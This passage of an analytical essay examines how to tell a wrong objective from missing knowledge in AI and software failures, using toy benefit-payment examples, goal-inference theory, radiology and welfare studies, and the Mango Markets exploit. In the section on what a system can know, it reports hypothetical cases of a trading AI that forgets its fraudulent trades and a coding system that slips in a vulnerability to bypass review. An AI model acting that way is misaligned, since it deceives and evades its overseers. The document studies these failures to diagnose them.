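Distinguishing the two causes requires separating facts about the situation, such as the presence of lava ahead, from facts about what people want, such as Alice's preference not to lose her robot. A reward that fails to reflect that preference is a wrong objective.

This distinction leads to different diagnoses for different versions of the lava experiment. In the simplest version, the robot can detect lava but the reward does not penalise it, so changing the reward would be enough. In a harder version, a classifier labels each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target before the robot scores it, and the classifier may well label some of the lava as target. A penalty for lava would have no effect because no patch is ever labelled lava, and adding the label without the penalty might not help either. The robot needs both. Inverse reward design also performed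 worse in this version.

### Puddles, seagulls and a dirty floor

Saisubramanian and colleagues reject the reduction. In their opening example, designers have carefully tested that a self-driving car yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but it drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people on the pavement.

This example counts against the position of Saisubramanian and colleagues. They explain that driving fast through puddles is optimal for a car that minimises travel time, and that its model does not account for the undesirability of splashing pedestrians. But even if the car could predict exactly where the water would land, it would not slow down, because its objective gives the splash no weight. Missing knowledge would be the problem if the objective already gave weight to keeping pedestrians dry but the car could not tell that the puddle was deep. Saisubramanian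 and colleagues make this distinction themselves later, when they note that a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without being aware that the scratch is undesirable.

The car that stopped for seagulls in Boston is a better example, but the diagnosis depends on how the engineers had written its rule about obstacles. If the rule was "do not hit anything", the car only needed to know that birds move when a car edges towards them. If it was "do not approach anything closer than two metres", that fact would not have helped, and the engineers would have had to rewrite the rule. The developers later added the knowledge, which suggests the first rule. However, engineers sometimes add such "knowledge" as a new instruction about what to do near birds, and it is then hard to tell whether they have supplied missing knowledge or corrected a wrong objective.

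A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida, which the same article mentions briefly, is a better example. It ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. Its task was to remove dirt from the floor, and it failed at that task, so explaining the failure doesn't require adding a new value. A machine with the same objective and the information that this kind of dirt spreads would have stopped or gone round it. This assumes that the objective was a clean floor. A machine rewarded for the dirt it picked up might have carried on even with that information.

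### Situations that look the same

All of these verdicts involve some guessing about what the designers wrote. A formal test avoids this by assuming the system has the correct objective and checking whether any loss remains.

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that contains no ambulances. A car that learns to drive in it has no feature for emergency vehicles, so a road with an ambulance looks the same to it as a road without one, a problem researchers call perceptual aliasing. The car should pull over and stop when an ambulance is nearby and otherwise drive at the speed limit, but no amount of practice in the simulator can teach it to do both. According to *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011), early work on perceptual aliasing either had the agent avoid ambiguous states or gave it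 a short-term memory, since what it perceived a moment ago may show which state it is in now.

This is the same condition that ruled out a correct specification for the training tape, and it limits objectives for the same reason. Let *s* be the true situation, *o* what the system observes and *a* an action. The designers can define the objective *U*(*a*, *s*) on the true situation, so that it rewards pulling over when there is an ambulance. But the system has to choose its action by the average

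E[ *U*(*a*, *s*) | *o* ]

which is the same for any two situations with the same *o*. Mentioning ambulances in the objective therefore does not help a car that cannot detect them.

Decision theorists call the remaining loss the value of information. For a missing fact *f*, it is the difference between what the best decisions achieve with the fact and what they achieve without it:

VOI = E[ maxₐ E[ *U* | *a*, *o*, *f* ] ] − E[ maxₐ E[ *U* | *a*, *o* ] ]

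Consider an invented example. A benefits office has 100 records that look identical, and 50 of them belong to people who are no longer eligible. (A real check of Child Benefit against airline records raised a similar problem.) Stopping a payment to an ineligible person gains 10, stopping a payment to an eligible person costs 5, and leaving a payment alone counts as zero. If the program stops all the payments, the result is

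50 × 10 − 50 × 5 = 250

No rule based on the record does better, because each stop is worth 2.5 on average and stopping only some of the payments, say by lottery, would lower the expected total. With data on who is eligible, the program would stop only the 50 ineligible payments and gain 500, so the missing fact is worth 250. The program's objective is correct and its code works, but 50 eligible people lose their money.

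Some readers will think that losing a payment harms a family by more than 5. That is a disagreement about the objective, and it changes the size of the loss from not knowing the fact but doesn't eliminate it. If a share *q* of the records is ineligible and a wrongful stop does harm *c*, knowing the fact is worth the smaller of 10*q* and (1 − *q*)*c* per record. This is above zero whenever some people are eligible, some are not, and wrongful stops do any harm. It grows with *c* until wrongful stops are so harmful that the program does best to stop no payments.

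So missing knowledge can't always be reduced to a wrong objective, because no change of objective can remove this loss. But the test is easy to pass, since almost any decision would improve with some fact that nobody has. Before blaming anyone for a missing fact, an investigator would also want to know whether someone could have supplied it and whether doing so would have been worth the effort.

### Asking or abstaining

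Defenders of the reduction can reply that a good objective accounts for the system's own uncertainty, so it would have led the program to ask someone or do nothing.

Doing nothing with the 100 records yields zero instead of 250. Asking staff to check them all yields 500 − 100 = 400 if each check costs 1. The reply is right that once the program may refer a case to a person, one action is acceptable for both kinds of record, and the impossibility disappears. But the improvement comes from the fact that the staff supply. With a good objective, the office can work out how much that fact is worth, but not the fact itself. If each check costs 3, checking every record yields only 200, and the same objective favours stopping every payment without checking.

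Often the checks take a lot of time or effort. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, an office cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside a stray phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it could not ask about every object on the floor.

Russell makes a related point. If no further evidence can arrive, a machine that is unsure of its objective should act exactly like one that pursues the average of the possibilities, so uncertainty about the goal improves behaviour only when there is some way to resolve it. Suppose the benefits program thinks a wrongful stop is equally likely to cost 5 or 55. If it cannot find out which, it should treat the cost as 30 and stop nobody. If it can find out, it should stop everyone if the cost is 5 and nobody if the cost is 55, which yields 125 on average.

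A system also needs a signal that it should ask for help. The car from the simulator would drive past the ambulance without registering any uncertainty. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use human corrections and demonstrations to train a second model that predicts where the agent is likely to go wrong, so that it can ask for help there. In tests on two games, this helped the agent choose when to ask. But the method assumes that the missing feature correlates with something the agent can detect, such as a vehicle's size or colour. A long run of acceptable actions does not prove that a state is safe, because a different situation that looks the same to the agent may still occur. With the 100 identical records, the program would have no basis for asking about one person before another.

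Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer failed to foresee will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as the lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key, which again means getting the missing information from someone who has it.

### When both are wrong

In practice a system may have a bad objective and lack an important fact at the same time. To deal with such cases, the repair test needs a more exact form. Let *V*(*g*, *i*) be the value of what the system does when it has objective *g* and information *i*, always judged by the correct objective, *g*\*. Assume that the code works and nobody is attacking. Then the loss from missing a fact *f* is

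*V*(*g*\*, *i* + *f*) − *V*(*g*\*, *i*)

and the loss from the wrong objective is

*V*(*g*\*, *i* + *f*) − *V*(*g*, *i* + *f*)

Each formula starts from a fully repaired system and undoes one of the repairs. Using the formulas requires knowing the system's actual objective, and inferring that from its behaviour is a separate problem.

In a modified version of the example, stopping an eligible payment costs 30, and the program's own objective gives it 10 points for every payment it stops, whoever was receiving it. There are four possible combinations.

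| Objective | Information | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for every stop | The record only | Stops all 100 payments | −1,000 |
| Corrected | The record only | Stops none | 0 |
| 10 points for every stop | The record and eligibility | Stops all 100 payments | −1,000 |
| Corrected | The record and eligibility | Stops the 50 ineligible payments | 500 |

With the corrected objective and no further information, the program stops nobody because an average stop is worth (10 − 30) / 2, or −10 points. In this case the reply about abstaining is largely right, since a better objective prevents all of the harm. Adding information about who is eligible without correcting the objective achieves nothing, because a program that earns 10 points for every stop would act the same with or without that information.

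Extra information can even make matters worse when the objective is wrong. If a program earned points for every stop that nobody contested, data on past appeals would help it pick the families least likely to object.

The original repair test attributes the failure to the objective alone, although the missing fact also matters. How much the fact appears to matter depends on the order of the repairs. If the office corrects the objective first, it gains 1,000, and adding the fact then gains another 500. If it adds the fact first, it gains nothing and would probably decide that it had wasted its money on the data. Correcting the objective would then gain 1,500.

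Real systems can have the same problem. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Other researchers had proposed using feedback to teach robots to avoid such damage, by adding a penalty to the objective. But these methods rely on the robot's model of the room including the features it needs. If the rug is missing, the robot may be unable to learn what to avoid. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that the user rearrange the room instead, for example by moving the rug. This can prevent the harm without changing the objective, the code or the robot's information, so, like having a person approve high book prices, it doesn't identify the cause.

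Game theory offers a standard way of sharing out a joint gain when the order matters. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages what each contributor adds over all the possible orders. For the benefits office there are two orders:

Objective: (1,000 + 1,500) / 2 = 1,250

Fact: (500 + 0) / 2 = 250

The two shares add up to the total improvement of 1,500, but the division is partly a convention. Correcting the objective alone adds 1,000, supplying the fact alone adds nothing, and the last 500 appears only when the office makes both repairs. The Shapley value splits that 500 equally because it treats the contributors symmetrically, not because either repair produces half of it by itself.

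The shares also depend on how people count the repairs. Suppose working out who is eligible takes two facts, each useless without the other. There are then three repairs and six possible orders. The objective's share falls to about 1,167 and the two facts' combined share is about 333, even though the program and the harm are unchanged.

These shares also depend on the program's other beliefs. With the corrected objective, the program stops nobody's payments only because it correctly estimates how many people are ineligible. If it wrongly put the figure at 80 per cent, a stop would seem to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, and the program would stop all the payments. Neither correcting the objective nor supplying the missing fact would then achieve anything alone, so the Shapley value would give each repair 750, triple the missing fact's previous share.

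Statistical methods for diagnosing errors also depend on which causes their designers include. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) sorts errors into blind spots, which come from features the actor cannot perceive, and execution errors, which happen even though the actor perceives the situation correctly. Blind spots call for better perception, while training or reminders may reduce execution errors. In one test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not tell the colours apart, and it also chose a random action 10 per cent of the time. From 100 observations, the method gave the correct blind spot a probability of 70 per cent but overestimated the rate of random actions at 40 per cent. When the agent acted randomly more often, a version of the method that made almost no allowance for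 random actions wrongly inferred additional blind spots. Both versions assumed the right policy was known, so neither had a separate category for an agent with a different goal.

The boundary between context ignorance and a wrong objective is therefore clear in principle. In the original benefits example, the two formulas attribute the whole loss of 250 to the missing fact. For a robot that can already see the vase in its path, the whole loss comes from the objective. When a wrongful stop costs 30 and every stop earns points, the formulas attribute 500 to the missing fact and 1,500 to the objective. These add up to 2,000, but making both repairs recovers only 1,500, because 500 of the improvement requires both and the formulas count it twice. There is no uniquely correct way to divide that 500 between the two causes. If an investigator reports all four results in the table, the office has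 enough information to choose a repair, which it would not have from a single percentage of blame.

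## Finding the cause by adding the missing fact

To fill in those four results, an investigator has to know which objective the program is pursuing. This is easy to find out for a short pricing rule if the code is available. But a trained network has no line of code that specifies its goal, and companies often keep their code private, so the investigator may have only the system's behaviour to go on. The investigator cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the goal or the information was wrong.

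### Two programs that act alike

Suppose that the benefits office tries out two invented programs, A and B. Half of its 100 identical records again belong to ineligible people, a rightful stop gains 10 and a wrongful stop does 30 points of harm, so the best policy is to stop nobody. Program A estimates correctly that half the people are ineligible, but its objective counts harm to eligible families at a sixth of its real size, 5 instead of 30. Program B counts the harm in full but estimates that six people in seven are ineligible. They value stopping a payment as follows:

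A: 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 5 = 2.5

B: 6/7 × 10 − 1/7 × 30 ≈ 4.3

Both values are positive, so both programs stop all 100 payments, for a result of −1,000.

Offering the programs other choices does not show an auditor which one has the wrong goal, however long the auditor watches. Suppose the office adds milder options, such as halving or delaying a payment, each of which gains *x* if the person is ineligible and does harm *y* if the person is eligible. A values an option at 1/2 × (*x* − *y*/6), and B at 6/7 × (*x* − *y*/6). B's figure is always 12/7 times A's, so the two programs rank any list of these options in the same order.

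The problem affects every decision-maker that maximises expected utility, which means choosing the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of a state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good the action is in that state. Choices depend only on the products. If someone divides the utilities in one state by six, multiplies its probability by six and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, every choice stays the same. Economists have known this for decades. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, calls it well known that ordinary choices cannot reveal beliefs unless one assumes that utility does not depend on the state. For benefit payments that assumption would be odd, since stopping a payment is harmful in one state and useful in the other.

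Two methods can get round the problem. Tsakas adds a proxy, which is a further uncertain event in which the decision-maker has no stake once the original state is known. Choices about the proxy reveal how likely the decision-maker thinks it is in each state, and these estimates can be used to work out beliefs about the states themselves. For example, if someone thinks the proxy has an 80 per cent chance of occurring in one state and 20 per cent in the other, and accepts that its overall chance is 50 per cent, they must think the two states equally likely. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that choices often identify both beliefs and utilities when people depart from expected utility. Neither method is easy to use on a benefits program. A program in use faces only the choices that arise in its job, and if its designers built it to maximise an average, it doesn't depart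 from expected utility in the way that Mononen's result requires.

### A goal for every pattern of behaviour

Programs A and B at least reason correctly from their goals. Without that assumption the difficulty gets much worse, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a decision-maker as a pair. One part is a reward function, *R*, which expresses its goal. The other is a planner, *p*, which turns the goal into a policy, π, a complete list of what the decision-maker does in every situation. All its biases and mistakes belong to the planner. An observer sees only the result:

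*p*(*R*) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the equation true, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the reward.

A program that stops every payment might therefore have the goal of stopping payments and pursue it well. It might instead have the goal of keeping every payment going but always choose the worst action for that goal. Or its planner might ignore the goal entirely. All three explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so we can't tell which is right by observing the program further.

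Armstrong and Mindermann argue that dismissing the perverse program as far-fetched and choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. By that measure, some of the silly explanations are among the simplest, because they require little more than a description of the behaviour. The explanation people would find reasonable, with its particular mixture of aims and human failings, requires a longer program. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the reasonable one. This argument is less rigorous than the theorem because it relies on a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that is.

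They were writing about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, and they conclude that such machines need "normative assumptions" about people's goals or reasoning that no observation can supply. Investigators of failed software are in a better position, because they may be able to consult design documents, training records or the designers. But they also rely on assumptions when they infer a system's goal from its behaviour.

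### What a system can know

An investigator might hope to avoid the question of goals by asking whether the system knew about the harm. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes this way, and they define knowing in terms of reasons. A harmful output has an intrinsic reason if it stems from a factor that the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or its training. It has an extrinsic reason if the factor lies in the surroundings and was not given to the system, as with the joke at the funeral. The system does not have to be able to state an intrinsic reason, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to detect it.

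For a neural network, this suggests a test. If a probe could detect from the network's activity that the user was at a funeral, the joke was misalignment in this sense; otherwise, it was a mistake. A positive result would still leave some doubt, since a network can carry information that it doesn't use to choose its output.

One of the paper's scenarios shows how far this sense of "knowing" is from the everyday one. Training rewards a share-trading AI system for making money and penalises it when it is caught trading on inside information. This may favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. Shah and colleagues count this system as misaligned despite its false belief, because faulty rewards produced the belief. The repair test supports this classification, because correcting the belief would probably not last when further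 training under the same rewards would favour the false one again.

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) instead calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys someone apples, not knowing they prefer oranges, is aligned but misinformed. An aligned assistant may also miss a harmful side effect because it doesn't know enough about the world, or fail to recognise that the side effect is bad because it doesn't know enough about the person. More knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The two definitions can conflict when training leaves a well-meaning assistant with a bias. The assistant could be aligned in Christiano's sense, but Shah and colleagues would call its biased outputs misaligned.

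Under Christiano's definition of alignment, context ignorance is a distinct cause of failure, since an aligned system can still do harm because it lacks facts. But this only helps an investigator who can identify the system's motives, and Christiano admits that it is unclear how to apply the idea of motives to AI. He thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised people for reproduction, but most people are not trying to have as many children as possible. He adds that it may not be meaningful to talk about alignment at all for systems with very low capabilities.

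That remark applies to the booksellers' programs and to most software that stops benefit payments. Hand-written rules have no motives and no network to probe, but they could still "know" a fact in more than one sense. If the word covers everything that went into making a system, as Shah and colleagues allow for training, then hand-written rules "know" whatever their designers knew. The pricing programs would then have "known" what a textbook costs, and almost every harm done by crude software with well-informed owners would count as misalignment. That would hide the useful finding that the program lacked a fact somebody had.

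It works better to use "know" in a narrower sense, in which a rule-based system knows a fact if the fact can affect what it does. Engineers can test this by changing only the stored value and seeing whether the action changes. An organisation's database can therefore hold a fact that the system doesn't know, as happened when Britain's tax authority removed an employment check from its reviews of Child Benefit. Unlike judgements about motives, the test gives the same result whoever runs it.

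### When the goal and the information were both sound

Some failures remain after an investigator has ruled out both a wrong objective and missing information. Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an unintended goal that fits its training data but leads to bad results in new situations. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests is a simple example. Suppose its designers wanted it to open chests and rewarded it for doing so, and it could see every key and chest. If keys were scarce during training, an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would have earned about as much reward as one that tried to open chests. The difference in behaviour appeared only where keys were plentiful.

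None of the four repairs works here, because the code runs as intended, nobody attacked the agent, the reward was already right, and the agent could see everything relevant. Including some levels full of keys in the training would have helped. For systems that learn, the repair test therefore needs a fifth option, changing the training examples.

Context ignorance concerns a fact about the situation in which the system acts. The finished agent had the facts about its level, and telling it more about keys would not have made it pursue chests. The missing information was about the goal, because the training levels did not show which one the designers meant. Shah and colleagues make a similar point when they trace the problem to a specification that several goals fit equally well in training. The training process has the same difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found for an observer, because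 rewards respond to what an agent does and different goals can lead to the same actions.

Faulty rewards and faulty generalisation can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose reward depends on how many of its proposed changes go into use. It learns to aim for accepted changes instead of good code. Later, when it has more permissions and less supervision, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it bypass review. Telling this system that its reviewers would object would not change its behaviour, because it has already taken their objections into account.

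### Which facts separate a goal from a belief

Such examples suggest that we can tell the causes apart by changing only the system's information and seeing what happens. The choice of fact matters, as programs A and B show.

| Information added | Program A (wrong goal) | Program B (wrong estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops all 100 payments | Stops all 100 payments |
| A clue that is three times as common among eligible people | Spares people with the clue | Spares people with the clue |
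| The true share of ineligible people, 50 per cent | Stops all 100 payments | Stops none |
| Each person's eligibility | Stops the 50 ineligible payments | Stops the 50 ineligible payments |

Adding the clue doesn't distinguish the programs, because it divides the odds of ineligibility by three in both. For a person with the clue, A's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:3 and B's from 6:1 to 2:1, and at those odds each program assigns a stop a negative value. Adding the true share does distinguish them, because it corrects B's estimate and leaves A's unchanged.

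Full data on eligibility would be the best repair but a poor test of what caused the failure. With that data, A would make no wrongful stops, so it would behave perfectly even though its objective gives them too little weight. An investigator who saw the harm disappear might conclude that A had only lacked information. But either repair would have prevented A's loss of 1,000. Correcting the objective brings the result to 0, and supplying the data brings it to 500. If only the data were supplied, the flaw in A's objective would remain and could cause harm when the data next became unreliable.

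Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this method, since a response to new information is just more behaviour. The method has to assume that the system uses that information sensibly. If program B had no way to revise its estimate, it would go on stopping payments after being given the true share, and would look exactly like A. Engineers can often check this assumption for software by reading the code, but it can turn out to be false for people and trained networks.

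### The broken leg

The best-known example of a missing fact comes from *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl. An equation based on a professor's age, subject and personality gives a probability of 0.9 that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the equation.

The equation's goal of accurate prediction and its arithmetic may both be sound, and its predictions may well be right for nine in ten people like the professor. Adding a variable for broken legs would not help much. Few people in the data will have had a broken leg on the night in question, so the variable's weight is hard to estimate, and the list of equally rare obstacles is endless. The practical alternative is to let a person who knows the missing fact overrule the equation.

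Meehl did not think this justified overruling equations freely. In nearly all of the roughly twenty studies he reviewed, statistical methods predicted at least as well as clinicians. People who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many, and their errors can outweigh the benefit of the justified exceptions. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a person's extra knowledge helps.

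### X-rays with and without a patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, either alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can matter a good deal because a pale patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, the patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

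Radiologists differ in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's own readings under different conditions. One group of 159 read 60 cases each, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read all 60 of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 cases twice, first without the AI predictions and then with them. For each medical condition a patient might have, the radiologists estimated its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

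The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. On a scale from 0 to 1, the radiologists' probabilities differed from this standard by an average of 0.22. Seeing the clinical history reduced the gap by 4.0 per cent, or a little under 0.01. The effect was statistically significant but small. Part of it may also reflect the standard itself, because the five specialists had read the histories too. A radiologist who had read the same notes would tend to agree with them more, whether or not the specialists were right.

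Still, this is direct evidence that a missing fact can cause errors by itself, because the radiologists' aims, training and X-rays were the same in both conditions and only the information changed. The comparison does not show whether the history would have helped the AI system, CheXpert, which made its predictions from the images alone. Legal and practical obstacles make it hard to collect patient histories for training such systems.

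Seeing the AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though CheXpert was more accurate than 78 per cent of them and they moved their probabilities 18.3 per cent closer to its predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when CheXpert was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when CheXpert was unsure.

The researchers traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the predictions as independent evidence. Suppose a patient has even odds of a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4:1. CheXpert detects the same shadow and also arrives at 4:1. A radiologist who treats these as separate findings will multiply them and get 16:1, although there is only one shadow. The researchers calculated that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, it is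 usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

This matters for the repair test because adding relevant information can fail to help. A perfect reasoner never does worse on average with more information, but these radiologists sometimes did. So if an investigator supplies a fact and the harm continues, the system may have had the wrong goal, or it may have lacked the fact at first and then misused it once supplied.

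The experiment is older than its latest version suggests. A further analysis of its data came out in 2024, and CheXpert dates from 2019. The comparison between radiologists and AI may therefore be outdated, but the effect of the clinical history does not depend on how good CheXpert was.

### Call screeners and faulty risk scores

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what happens when people have facts that a deployed system lacks. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using records of past welfare involvement, criminal justice and health. Staff later found that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated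 the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the county introduced the tool.

The workers paid attention to the tool, sending 71 per cent of the highest-risk cases for investigation after it arrived, up from 58 per cent before. But they did not rely on it alone. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. The results suggest that they chose well. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in this range led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other cases they investigated.

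The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. There, the tool marked some cases as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. They investigated 66 per cent of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those wrongly marked because of the fault.

The workers had the call itself and could still look up the correct records, so they could have disagreed with the score without noticing any fault in the tool. A worker who had just heard an alarming call about a family with a long history would have had reason to investigate regardless of the score. Some disagreements would also have come from a difference in aims rather than from the worker having information the tool lacked. The tool predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home or be the subject of another call, while the workers also had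 to consider things like recent investigations and available staff.

This was not an experiment. Nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, and doing so would have been unethical. The workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this helped them. People who learn the job with a score on the screen may be worse at working without it.

The case also shows how a defect can produce ignorance. Many of the wrong inputs were zeros that faulty database queries had returned in place of real values, so the tool scored families as if parts of their history did not exist. Correcting the queries would have prevented this, so by the repair test the cause was a software defect, even though the immediate problem was missing information. Other inputs were wrong because people's roles change as a case develops, and the perpetrator may turn out to be someone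 other than the person staff first identified. Correcting the code could not have supplied that information on the day of the call.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Radiologists and call screeners vary from one case to the next, and so do language models, which can respond differently to the same request each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this variation to sort errors. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts:

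error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The paper tested several models from 2025 on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and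 left the bias unchanged. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Bias in a model's errors is useful evidence about how the model fails, but it isn't enough to identify the cause. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a missing fact can also produce it. A car that learned to drive in a simulator without ambulances will drive past every ambulance it meets, so its error is all bias, even though its objective may be good.

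A missing fact can also show up as variance. Suppose that a language model has to decide whether to stop an eligible family's payment, and that it does so in a share *r* of its runs. If a stop counts as 1 and the correct answer is 0, then

error = *r*, bias² = *r*², variance = *r*(1 − *r*)

and the share of variance is 1 − *r*. If the model always assumes that families it knows nothing about are ineligible, *r* is 1 and the error is all bias. If it guesses at random, *r* is 1/2 and half the error is variance. The model lacks the same fact in both cases. A model with a wrong goal could produce either figure too.

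The authors further divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. A missing fact would fall into the first gap, along with any unintended goal the model had learned. The authors believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but warn that it could come to dominate as models improve where training objectives are poor.

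The split does show that a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in half of its runs, whether or not it is told who needs the file. If someone runs it once without that fact and once with it, there is a 25 per cent chance that it will delete the file only the first time, and the fact will appear to have prevented the harm. Even with 30 runs under each condition, the rates of harm would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

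With language models, a further complication is that a fact in the instructions is also a hint. Telling an agent that an auditor needs a folder suggests that somebody wants the folder kept. If the agent then leaves it alone, its earlier failure may have come from lacking either the fact or the instruction. A better test would put the fact where the agent would come across it while working, such as in the folder's records, and compare the results with those from an equally long note about something irrelevant.

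## Missing knowledge and deliberate exploitation

Many attackers only exploit a system's existing lack of information, and in those cases exploitation may just be context ignorance that somebody has noticed. An attacker still looks like a separate cause of failure because running a system many times shows how often it fails on cases that arise by chance, and the rate can be very different when someone chooses cases to make it fail.

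### Chance and choice

An attacker who exploits a system's missing knowledge creates a situation that the system cannot distinguish from an innocent one. A trading program receives the same list of orders whether the sellers intend to fill them or, like the London trader Navinder Sarao, plan to cancel them.

Consider an invented program that grants $1,000 loans against collateral and earns $2 on each good loan. In one case in 10,000 the collateral is worthless, although nothing in the program's data shows it, and the lender loses the whole $1,000. Over 10,000 loans the expected profit is

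9,999 × $2 − 1 × $1,000 = $18,998

so lending is the right policy given what the program can observe. Now suppose that a borrower works out which worthless collateral passes the check. He can bring it every time, and 10,000 loans to him would lose $10 million. The rule and the program's information are the same as before. Only the frequency of the dangerous case has changed, from one in 10,000 to every time.

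Even a few attackers are enough to ruin the lender. If they take a share α of the loans, the average profit per loan is about

(1 − α) × $1.90 − α × $1,000

which falls to zero when α is about 0.0019, or one loan in 530. Ordinary testing would probably give no warning, since a random sample of 1,000 innocent loans has a 90 per cent chance of containing no bad one. An attacker who can try different kinds of collateral cheaply has to find the blind spot only once.

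Attackers also change the value of information. Suppose an inspector could always spot worthless collateral. If bad loans happen only by accident, an inspection is worth 10 cents a loan, and a lender would be right to refuse one that cost 50 cents. If attackers take out one loan in 1,000, an inspection is worth about $1.10. So whether someone should have supplied a missing fact can depend on whether they should have expected an attack.

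### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was a platform for trading, lending and borrowing cryptocurrencies. It ran on blockchain programs, and no staff approved individual loans. Users could borrow against the assets in their accounts, including unrealized gains. The platform valued these assets and gains using a price feed that collected prices from a few outside exchanges.

On 11 October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, put about $5 million into each of two accounts. He then used one account to sell the other about 480 million perpetuals on MNGO, Mango's own token, which was trading at about 4 cents. A perpetual is a contract with no expiry date whose value follows the price of a token. Because Eisenberg was on both sides, he could not gain or lose overall from the contracts themselves.

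He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges. So little of it changed hands there that his purchases drove the price up to 91 cents at its peak, and the price feed passed this on to Mango. The buying account now showed a gain of roughly

480 million × ($0.91 − $0.04) ≈ $418 million

He used this collateral to withdraw other people's cryptocurrency, which prosecutors valued at about $110 million. The price of MNGO soon collapsed, and so did the value of the collateral. He returned about $67 million after a vote by Mango's token holders.

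| Step | What the platform recorded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the positions | A buyer and a seller agree on a price | One person trades with himself |
| Price feed | MNGO rises from 4 cents to as much as 91 | One buyer pushes up a thin market |
| Collateral | One account gains about $418 million | The losing account cannot pay |
| Withdrawal | A user borrows against ample collateral | The platform's depositors lose their money |

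Each of these circumstances could occur innocently on its own, since thinly traded tokens sometimes jump in price and some users hold large positions. An accidental loss on this scale would have required a huge position, a twentyfold price rise and a large withdrawal within the same short period, and Eisenberg arranged all three.

### Convictions and acquittals

In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The US Justice Department said this was its first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

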